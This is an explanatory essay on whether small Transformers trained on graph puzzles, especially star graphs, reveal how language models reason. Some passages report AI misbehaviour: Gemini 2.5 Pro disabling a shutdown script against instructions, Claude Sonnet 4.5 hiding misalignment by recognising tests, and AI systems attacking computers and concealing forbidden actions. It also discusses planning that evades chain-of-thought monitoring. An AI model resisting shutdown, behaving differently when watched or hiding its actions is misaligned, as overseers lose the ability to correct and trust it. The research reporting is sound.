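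In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence from real networks. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent of them are when the model is given later improvements to the architecture and its size and training data are kept the same.

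Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, quoted by Mowshowitz, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Hindustan Times reports that he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500.

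If Cammarata is right, overlapping computations are less of an obstacle than many people thought, and a mechanism from a small model might be easier to recognise in a large one. But his results also reduce the need for small models, because researchers who can read a language model's neurons have less use for a simplified substitute. His account of InceptionV1, a full image-recognition model, shows how one convenient model can mislead a whole field, so this problem isn't specific to toy tasks.

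Other researchers dispute how much has changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and said that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used, and suggests testing the explanations on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. In one proposed test, the model has to predict the next observation from a randomly generated process with hidden states. This artificial task resembles a graph puzzle, but the model being studied is a language model.

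### Puzzles with known answers

Researchers who study path-finding already know several good algorithms for it, which helps them recognise what a model is doing. They have no such algorithms to compare against for most of what a language model does. A method that uncovers a familiar algorithm in a toy model may still be useless when nobody knows what to look for.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2023. He compared working out a network's algorithm to program synthesis, the notoriously hard problem of getting a computer to write a program. People wouldn't make much progress on program synthesis by writing and studying simple algorithms for search or modular addition, so Casper thought toy problems were fundamentally easier than real ones. He accepted that basic insights can be valuable, but said toy work should at some point lead to tools that compete with other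 engineering methods. He saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years of research on circuits.

Modular addition is also a good example for the other side. Nanda studied a one-layer Transformer that adds numbers and wraps round at a fixed limit $p$, as a clock does at 12. The right answers were obvious, but the model's method was not. It represented each number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$, for certain whole numbers $k$, and combined the angles with identities such as

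$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Since a full turn of the circle leads back to the start, the sum wraps around without a separate step. Few programmers would add two numbers this way. Wang and colleagues' *ALPINE* reports a similarly surprising result, in that its model failed to learn some connections between nodes. Knowing the right answers to a task therefore doesn't tell us how a model finds them, though it does make it easier to notice when the model's method is incomplete.

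Casper's demand for useful tools is harder to meet, and researchers can also set up known answers in a language model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) praises an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. Marks and colleagues could check the answer, but the researchers looking for it had no textbook algorithm to guide them. The experiment keeps a known answer, which is one of the main advantages of graph puzzles, and avoids most of Casper's objection.

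### What else researchers could be doing

Even if toy tasks teach us something, researchers might learn more by spending their time on language models. Nanda and colleagues make this argument in the same post, which announced that their team was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". By this they mean choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress with concrete tasks.

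Their main example is work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to zero, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, that this work had become possible only recently, with much more capable models. The same experiment couldn't be done on a five-layer Transformer that finds paths, because that model can't recognise that it is being tested.

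The post recommends starting in settings that share important features with future AI systems. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models built to show a particular behaviour. The team warns that researchers who work with these models can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". But it says such projects can still be great if they have a convincing goal and a good way of measuring progress towards it.

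Jack Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

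Better tools for studying language models strengthen the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own feed-forward neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, the extra networks trained to untangle activations, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that interpretability's reputation as a toy-model science is out of date. Balsam has a commercial interest in saying so, but Goodfire has applied one of its methods to open models as large as Kimi K3.

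The DeepMind and Anthropic teams are choosing research for its effect on AI safety, so someone who mainly wants to know how Transformers compute could reasonably choose differently. Nanda and colleagues also accept that the most important insights may come from undirected basic science, and they want part of the field to pursue it. They argue only that too many researchers already do so. A stricter rule could prevent discoveries like that of induction heads, which researchers found in a two-layer model even simpler than GPT-2 Small.

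The other reply is that small models give researchers more control over training. Researchers can inspect and edit an open language model's activations, but few can afford to retrain it from scratch with one change. They can do this dozens of times with a small model trained to find paths in graphs. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for questions about what an existing model does, and weaker for questions about how training produced it.

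### Reasoning on the page

Many graph experiments test what a Transformer can compute in a single forward pass, but today's language models solve hard problems by writing long chains of thought. If most of their reasoning happens in that text, the limits of a single pass may explain little about what these models can do.

Nanda and colleagues' post describes a case in which researchers explained a model's behaviour from its text, without looking at its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the model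 always complied.

Davis raises a related doubt about *Physics of Language Models*. Part 2.1 concluded that a model's depth is crucial for its reasoning, because more steps of unwritten reasoning may need more layers. Davis notes that if this limited everything a model could produce, a Transformer of fixed depth couldn't write a long proof. Language models do write long proofs, partly because they can spread the work over many passes. Part 2.1 also qualifies its claim by saying that one layer may carry out several steps.

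Graph tasks can include written reasoning, as in Khona and colleagues' experiments, so this objection applies only to the single-pass versions. Those versions may be becoming more relevant. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore increasingly matters in practice what a model can do without writing anything down. Lindsey studies this by inspecting the activations of the language models themselves, so supporters of graph tasks still need to show that results from small models hold for large ones.

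## The position between: form hypotheses on graphs, test them in language models

Some researchers find a mechanism in a small Transformer trained on graphs and then check for it in a language model. Nanda complained that others skip this second step. On this view, graph tasks are a source of ideas, and an idea carries little weight until it has passed a test on a model trained on ordinary text.

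Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed this plan in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* They gave Llama2-7B prompts saying, for example, that species A is in genus B and genus B is in family C, and asked for A's family. When they added a second species with its own genus and family, the probability of the right answer fell by about half, as if the model were guessing between the two families. They then trained a three-layer Transformer on a symbolic version of the task. Each prompt contained five separate two-edge paths, and the model had to name the last node of the path that began at the query.

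For about 400 training steps, the small model picked at random among the five end nodes. After about 800 steps its accuracy jumped to 100 per cent, and the researchers worked out how the trained model finds the answer. Suppose the prompt contains the edges 7→2, 2→9, 4→5 and 5→1, and the query is 7. In the first layer, the second node of each edge stores a record of the first, so 2 is marked as following 7, and 9 as following 2. In the second layer, the query attends to the node that follows 7 and copies 2. In the third, it attends to the node that follows 2, which is 9.

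This procedure works however many irrelevant paths the prompt contains. Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that a language model fine-tuned on prompts with one irrelevant path would also answer correctly with several. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 such prompts, and it then answered correctly with high probability even with four irrelevant paths. But other procedures would also pass this test. For instance, a model could trace each end node back to its start and pick the end node that leads back to 7.

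### Four regimes

People often use "toy model" as if it meant one thing. In a February 2026 blog post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu, who trained as a physicist, points out that AI researchers can simplify the network and the data independently. This gives four regimes, and Liu calls everything except complex data with a complex network a toy model. Applied to the subject here, they look like this:

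| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | A five-layer Transformer trained to find paths | A language model given path-finding puzzles |
| **Complex data** | A two-layer Transformer trained on ordinary text | A language model answering users' questions |

The objections to graph tasks apply mostly to the top left. A path-finding puzzle in a prompt for Llama is just as artificial, but the model solving it is a real language model. Liu's example of simple data with a complex network is Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*, but much of that programme trains fairly small Transformers from scratch, so the category is loose. Davis's objection that a Transformer without broad training on text isn't a language model applies even to a large network if it is trained only on puzzles.

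Liu quotes the common criticism that even if something works in both a toy and a real model, "it may work for entirely different reasons". His answer is to move from one to the other by changing one feature at a time, so that if the behaviour changes, researchers know roughly where to look for the cause.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) comes close to this, though its steps are larger. It represents written reasoning as a path through a graph in which each node is the last few tokens and each edge adds one more. If the next token depends only on those few tokens, a model can learn the edges and combine them into paths it has never seen. Small Transformers trained on such graphs needed examples roughly in proportion to the number of edges, although there were vastly more paths.

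The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve equations. When the model restated the current equation after every step, so that it never had to look far back, it got 97.3 per cent right. When it listed the operations without restating the equation, it got 58.7 per cent, hardly better than with no written reasoning. They also hid most of Qwen3-14B's reasoning from it while it worked on GSM8K. It kept three quarters of its usual accuracy when it could see only the question and the latest 70 tokens, although its correct solutions normally ran to about 1,000 tokens. It got no answers right when it could see the question and 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead.

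### What a small model can establish

Suppose a small Transformer learns to find the first step of a path on new 12-node graphs in a single forward pass, and is right 99 per cent of the time. This refutes the claim that Transformers can't search ahead without writing out intermediate steps, at least on graphs of this size. A larger Transformer of the same design could in principle do the same, since its extra parts could go unused. We still wouldn't know whether it would learn to do this from training on human writing.

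Suppose the same Transformer trains on graphs where it has to look seven steps ahead, and after a million examples it still does no better than chance. This refutes the claim that any Transformer trained this way will learn the task, but it doesn't show that no Transformer can. Training on a mixture of easier and harder graphs might have helped, or starting with a model already trained on text. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found that fine-tuned language models got further than a tiny Transformer on star graphs.

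The learning rate may also have been wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. They measured text prediction, not path-finding, but the result probably carries over, so a failure in a very small model is weak evidence unless the researchers tried many settings.

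Neither success nor failure shows what a particular language model does. For example, the small Transformer might find routes by working backwards from the goal, and a language model might give the same correct answers to a puzzle about bus stops. The language model might also work backwards, but it could instead work forwards or choose the stop that the prompt mentions most often. To find out which method it uses, researchers have to write puzzles on which these methods give different answers, or intervene on the model's activations.

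### Four things that might transfer

When researchers say that a finding "holds" in a language model, they may mean that the language model's behaviour, algorithm, circuit or training dynamics match those of the small model, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

**Behaviour** is the easiest to check, because it only requires comparing outputs. The largest test of this kind, Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), compared architectures on five synthetic tasks, two of them on graphs. In one of the graph tasks, every node has a single outgoing edge, and the model must name the node $k$ steps away without writing down the nodes in between. The experiments favoured "Canon layers", a lightweight addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

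For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of mostly web text. Canon layers improved the Transformers in every matched comparison. At 8 billion parameters, Transformers with Canon layers reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens.

Another prediction was that Transformers learn to follow several links faster than "linear" models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. The large runs couldn't test this because almost every model was near chance on a two-link question about birth years. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did noticeably better, scoring about 50 per cent against a chance rate of 33. These were all base models, before any training on instructions or reasoning. Only a ranking of architectures carried over from the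 small models, and that ranking doesn't show how any of the architectures follows a link.

**An algorithm** is the series of intermediate results a model computes, whichever parts compute them. To show that a language model uses the same algorithm, researchers must intervene on those results. In the example with 7→2→9, they could replace the vector that holds node 2 with one that holds node 5. If the model follows one edge at a time, it should now answer 1.

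Comparing outputs can't replace this test, because models can give the same answers through different mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained Transformers to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB. In some training sets, certain tokens always played the same role, so a model could memorise roles instead of working out the pattern. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind was almost perfect either way. But when they altered the vector that should represent the pattern, 98 per cent of answers switched to the other pattern in models trained without such tokens, while almost none did in models trained only on such tokens.

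Dai's evidence from a pretrained model is weaker than evidence from an intervention. In a small Transformer trained to list the nodes of a given shape, the vector at the last position reflected which nodes belonged to the answer by the fourth layer, before the model had written any of them. *Graph for LLM (1)* reports a similar pattern in the higher layers of Llama when it lists triangles. This suggests that both models represent the answer before they write it, but they may compute it differently.

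A **circuit** is the set of parts that carry out the algorithm, and the connections between them. Earlier work on language models had found attention heads that convert tokens into abstract roles, followed by two further kinds of head that complete the pattern. Li and Webb's small models developed the first kind of head but finished the task by gradually rotating the vector at the last position. Studying only the small models would therefore have led to a correct prediction about just the first half of the language models' circuit.

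Requiring the same head in the same layer would be too strict. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and suggests comparing what parts do and how they connect as well as where they are.

**Training dynamics** are the order and timing in which abilities appear, so studying them requires copies of a model saved throughout training. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in all four sizes, though their positions varied much more. This is encouraging for comparisons across sizes, but all these models learned from the same text. Guo and colleagues also expected Llama to change abruptly during fine-tuning, as their small model had. They compared how Llama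 handled irrelevant paths before and after fine-tuning, which can't show whether the change was abrupt.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions, and each position implies different answers.

1. **Do mechanisms found on graphs appear in pretrained models?** Supporters of graph tasks should expect interventions to reveal the same intermediate results when a language model solves the same puzzle in words. Critics should expect other methods, or several at once. People in the middle should expect a mixture, with broad algorithms carrying over more often than exact circuits.

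2. **Do proofs predict what training finds?** A proof that no Transformer of a certain size can do a task applies to every model of that size that fits its assumptions, however it was trained. A proof that some setting of the weights works is less informative. Theorists had designed a method for following $k$ links whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Guo and colleagues' model instead learned the method that takes one link per layer, and so needs $k+1$ layers. Anyone who relies on such constructions should expect to find them in trained models, and sceptics should expect more cases like this one.

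3. **Does natural data change the mechanism?** If it doesn't, a pretrained model fine-tuned on paths should end up with much the same mechanism as a model that started from random weights. If it does, the two should respond differently to the same intervention even when both are accurate. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference: many synthetic datasets are flat or sequential, and lack the nested structure of language. Li and Webb's results also make data look important, since the mechanism depended on how varied the training data was, while several changes to the architecture made little difference.

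### Why not start with the language model?

The most serious objection to the middle position is that it makes the graph experiments unnecessary. If a finding counts only after someone confirms it in a language model, researchers could study the language model from the start.

*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's essay on a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, describes the same problem in animal experiments. We can't trust a result in rats without evidence from humans, but with enough evidence from humans, we don't need the rats. Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically feed aflatoxins to people, so they compared how the three species process them. Mice neutralise them very effectively at a later stage,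 while rats and humans don't, so rats were the better guide to the effect on humans.

The same approach could work for graph tasks. Researchers could check only whether Llama has found the genus before it names the family, without tracing everything it does with the species and families. But they have to know to check this stage, and the main reply to the objection is that analyzing how a small model works is one way to find that out.

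The comparison with medicine favours the critics in one respect, because experimenting on Llama doesn't raise the ethical concerns that experimenting on people does. A small model is therefore useful only if it leads to an idea that the large one wouldn't, or saves resources. Nadgir and colleagues' work is a mixed case. As they acknowledge, Aghajohari and colleagues had already found in 2025 that reasoning models stay accurate when they see only the question and their recent reasoning. The work on graphs added an explanation and led to the experiments on restating the equation. Those experiments also showed a drawback, as the models that restated the equation most often were the most easily misled by a wrong step inserted into their reasoning.

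Allen-Zhu estimates that a run on the synthetic tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs, which cost about $100,000 each at 8 billion parameters. He also argues that the small experiments distinguish architectures better because they show differences that the large runs miss. That may be true, but when a large run shows no difference, we can't tell from that result whether the run missed a real difference or whether the difference in the small experiment doesn't matter for language models.

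Researchers can also work in the opposite direction. Li and Webb started with a mechanism that others had found in language models, and used small models to study what kind of data produces it. They knew what to look for, and they could retrain their models, changing one property of the data at a time.

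## Planning ahead in a single pass: the star-graph experiments

Researchers have used star graphs to test the hypothesis that a model trained to predict the next token doesn't learn to plan, so it can continue along a path but can't tell at the start which path to take. They have tested models ranging from tiny Transformers to frontier language models.

### A task with one hard choice

A star graph has a central node and $k$ branches, each a chain of $m$ further nodes. The model receives the edges in random order, the centre, and the tip of one branch, and has to find the first node on the way to that tip. With three branches of three nodes ($k=3$, $m=3$), the branches might be:

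`7 2 9 4`
`7 5 1 8`
`7 3 6 0`

The prompt mixes up their edges:

`1 8 | 7 3 | 2 9 | 5 1 | 6 0 | 7 2 | 9 4 | 7 5 | 3 6   S 7 E 8`

The answer is 5, but a model can't tell this from node 7's immediate surroundings. Node 7's neighbours 2, 3 and 5 each appear in two edges and each begin a branch of the same length, and the labels are random. Node 5 differs only in that it leads to node 8, through node 1. A model that picks a neighbour at random is right a third of the time.

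A model could work forwards, following all three branches until one of them reaches 8. Working backwards is easier. Node 8 has an edge only to 1, and the other edge from 1 goes to 5, which is next to the centre. This takes about $m$ look-ups in a row and never requires a choice. The number $m$, or depth, therefore controls how far ahead the model has to look. (Some papers count the centre as part of the path, so what they call a five-node path has $m=4$.)

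### How the right answer can get in the way

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed this task to clarify a common criticism of language models, which is that small errors add up. If a model gets each token wrong 1 per cent of the time, an answer of 200 tokens will contain an error about 87 per cent of the time. Critics who make this argument assume that the model has learned to predict each token well, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that in some tasks it never does.

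Their models had to write the whole path, here `7 5 1 8`. In ordinary training, a model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it predicts the 1, it has already seen the 5, so it can find the edge `5 1` and copy the second node. It can predict the 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

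The trick doesn't help with the 5, because three edges leave node 7. Once the model has learned to copy, only the first step of the answer can still teach it to plan, and that step teaches very little. To find the 5, the model has to chain several look-ups. If any one of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward partial progress. If the model could try $C$ different operations at each of $m$ steps, it might have to search through $C^m$ combinations, which is 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model already inclined to repeat the same operation at every step has only $C$ options to try.

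The researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small Transformer with no prior training, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three fitted the training data on graphs with up to ten branches, but on new graphs they chose the right branch no more often than chance. To check that the models were copying, the researchers supplied a random first step, such as 3 in the example. The models then followed that branch to its end at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

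Two changes to the training made a large difference. In one, the researchers replaced the correct path in the model's input with dummy tokens, so that it had nothing to copy from. In the other, they asked for the path in reverse, starting from the target. GPT-2 Large then produced these percentages of correct paths:

| Graph | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, depth 4 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
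| 2 branches, depth 19 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 branches, depth 4 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 branches, depth 4 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |

With dummy tokens, GPT-2 Large also solved 98.8 per cent of graphs with two branches and depth 9. It had to produce the first node before writing any of the others, so a language model from 2019 could already look nine steps ahead in a single pass, although it didn't learn to do so from ordinary training. With the same method, the small Transformer solved only the easiest graphs, and Mamba solved none.

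In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which left nothing to copy. It still did no better than chance, which suggests that removing copying is not enough for the model to find the first step. Copying seems to do harm mainly because it lets the model predict the later nodes, which could otherwise have taught it to work backwards.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) confirms the order in which this happens. The model first learned to repeat the start node, then to put the target at the end, then to fill in the middle by copying. Its accuracy on the first choice kept improving on the training graphs, which it was memorising, but stayed at chance on new graphs.

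Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. An author may have to invent a character's secret before writing the scene it explains, but a model that reads the story in order can learn to explain the scene without learning to plan it. They present this as a conjecture, and they didn't test very large models.

### What a mixture of easy and hard graphs can teach

Saparov and colleagues got a very different result in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They asked only for the next node on the path, so copying was impossible. Their main model had six layers and hidden-state vectors of just 16 numbers, and each token could attend to all the others, including later ones.

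They compared three kinds of training data. The first consisted of random graphs, which rarely require a deep search. Even with 41 nodes, almost none needed more than six steps. The second consisted of star graphs of various sizes. The third, which they call the balanced distribution, contained graphs that required from 1 to 20 steps, with every number equally common. They also added extra nodes and edges to these graphs so that the model couldn't find the answer through shortcuts such as counting a node's connections.

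After 883 million examples, the model trained on random graphs did poorly even at five steps. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on the balanced graphs but less well on the random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds. A Transformer can therefore learn to look far ahead in a single pass, given the right examples. However, another model, trained on balanced graphs of up to 12 steps, could handle 13 and 14 steps but not more.

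Saparov and colleagues think the successful models use an algorithm they call path-merging. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. In the branch 7→5→1→8, for example, the set for 7 might contain 5 after one layer, the set for 5 might contain 1, and the set for 1 might contain 8. The second layer merges 5's set into 7's, adding 1, and 1's set into 5's, adding 8. The third layer merges 1's set into 7's, adding 8. The sets can double in size with each layer, so a few layers could be enough for a long path. A model could also do this in reverse, storing the nodes that can reach each node.

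To test this, they changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to find out what information those weights depended on. From the results they reconstructed the steps behind the model's answers on 2,000 graphs. They found an unbroken chain of merges leading to the answer in almost every case, but not in an untrained model. This is much better evidence than attention maps alone, though they acknowledge it doesn't rule out that the model used other methods alongside path-merging. They also found that the model often merged smaller sets than it could have, so its sets didn't double in size at every layer. That would explain why a model trained on up to 12 steps failed soon after 14.

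They trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points at each graph size, with 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero, which is the result their paper's title refers to. Larger models didn't solve the problem. On 31-node graphs, a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed.

Having models write out the search didn't remove the difficulty either. The researchers trained models to predict each step of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it hits a dead end and then backs up. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, but not less computation overall.

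From this, Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training probably won't give future Transformers robust search abilities. That is a large extrapolation from such small models, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. Their evidence that training data matters is more convincing. The same kind of model could fail at five steps or succeed at 20, depending on which graphs it was trained on.

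### Predicting several tokens at once

Instead of changing the graphs, researchers can change what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, it predicts the next $h$ tokens at each position, using a separate output for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\log p_j(x_{t+j}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sequence and $p_j$ is the probability from the output that predicts the token $j$ positions ahead. With $h=1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way but used only the first output when testing them, so the models still generated one token at a time.

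On star graphs with two branches and depth 4, models trained to predict one extra token reached 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent. Multi-token prediction makes copying less useful, but that explains only part of its advantage. The researchers also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and a model can't simply follow the only available edge. Next-token prediction began to work on these, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

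To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified Transformer with two layers on the smallest star graph, with two branches and depth 2. One of their examples contains the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the target 0 and the start 3:

`3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3`

The correct answer is 6, and the model finds it by working backwards. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it, so the last position picks up the target, 0, and the 0 in the edge `6 0` picks up 6. In the second layer, the last position attends to the matching 0 in that edge and copies the 6 stored there. This is close to an induction head, except that it retrieves the token before the match instead of the one after it.

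Huang and colleagues prove that training reaches this solution in two stages. The target is the second token of the answer after the start, and it always sits just before the last position in the prompt. In the simplified model, the extra output reads directly from the first layer, so learning to predict the target trains that layer to attend to the previous token. The second layer then only has to learn to match identical nodes.

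Next-token prediction gives the first layer worse guidance. Let $w(j)$ be the score that this layer gives to the token $j$ places back. At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, and the node the model should predict is never the one just before the last position. As a result,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w(1)} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w(j)} < 0 \quad \text{for } j \ge 2.$$

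Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it lowers $w(1)$, the one score that must be high for the solution to work.

The proof assumes that one layer is trained at a time, with some of the weights fixed. It covers only a single step backwards, because at depth 2 the answer is the node next to the target. The researchers also trained an ordinary eight-layer Transformer on graphs with five branches and depth 4. With next-token prediction, it got 97 per cent right on the training graphs but only 20 per cent on new ones, which is chance. When it predicted three tokens at a time, it got 100 per cent right on both, and its third and fourth layers attended mostly to the target. This is consistent with the model working backwards, but attention weights can't establish that it does.

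They also tried two puzzles that aren't presented as graphs. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In the satisfiability task, it has to set each of seven variables to true or false so that a formula with 45 conditions holds. Predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent on Countdown and from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent on satisfiability. The method therefore helps with more than path-finding, though it helped far more on satisfiability than on Countdown.

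These were again small models trained on a single task. Large language models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that it improves results on maths and programming. But DeepSeek-V3 uses a version that makes its predictions in sequence, which the proof doesn't cover. A model could also benefit from the extra predictions without working backwards.

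### One depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues tested much larger models on the star-graph task. They wanted to know how much planning a language model can do without writing it down, because some safety researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading models' chains of thought. This monitoring works less well if models can plan just as easily in a single pass.

In these experiments, each model had to predict only the first node and trained on graphs of a single depth. A model trained at depth 5 never saw a graph of depth 3 or 4, so it couldn't learn short paths first and then extend the method to longer ones. The experiments excluded depth 2, where the answer is next to the target.

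Accuracy isn't comparable between graphs with different numbers of branches, because guessing works better when there are fewer of them. Xu and colleagues therefore converted it into a skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{Accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70 per cent is therefore a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. Each model was tested with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and a depth counted as reached if the model's skill at that depth was clearly above chance for at least one of these branch counts.

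| Model | Training or prompting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Trained at depth 5, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen models | Trained to write out the path backwards | 20 |

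The small Transformer had perfect accuracy at depth 3 with up to five branches but performed at chance at depth 4. Giving it 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or longer vectors didn't help. Fine-tuned language models easily handled ten branches, which the small Transformer couldn't, but managed only one or two more steps of depth. The number of nodes doesn't explain the difficulty with depth, since GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches and depth 6 but solved a 31-node graph with ten branches and depth 3.

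The last two rows suggest that the hard part is finding the method. Language models that Xu and colleagues trained directly at depths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing, but models trained at depth 5 could solve some graphs at those depths. When the training answers spelled out the path from the target back to the first node, the Qwen models learned the task within about 20 updates, even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested.

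They also taught the small Transformer to write out the backward path, then removed the written steps one at a time until it gave only the answer. It could then solve graphs with two branches at depth 6 in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached by itself. With more branches, it still mostly failed beyond depth 3.

The exact depths in the table are less reliable than they appear. Qwen3-32B reached depth 5 with four and five branches but was at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at depth 5 except with four branches, where it was at chance. There is no obvious reason why four branches should be harder than both three and five, so whether a model finds the method may depend partly on luck in training. Repeating the runs might have raised some of the figures.

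The amount of training data also varied. The smaller Qwen models were trained on 10,000 graphs, the 32-billion-parameter ones on 2,000, and GPT-4o on only 100, because of the cost. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, since accuracy drops from almost perfect to chance when the depth increases by one, but they can't rule out that it would help GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues could only prompt GPT-5.4, because OpenAI doesn't let the public fine-tune it. They switched off its hidden reasoning and used 100 test graphs per setting. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. It was still detectably better than chance at depth 7, but not at depth 8. So "seven steps" doesn't mean that it solves such graphs reliably. Fine-tuning might have taken it further, since GPT-4o reached depth 4 with examples in the prompt and depth 5 after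 fine-tuning.

### Why the earlier results seemed to conflict

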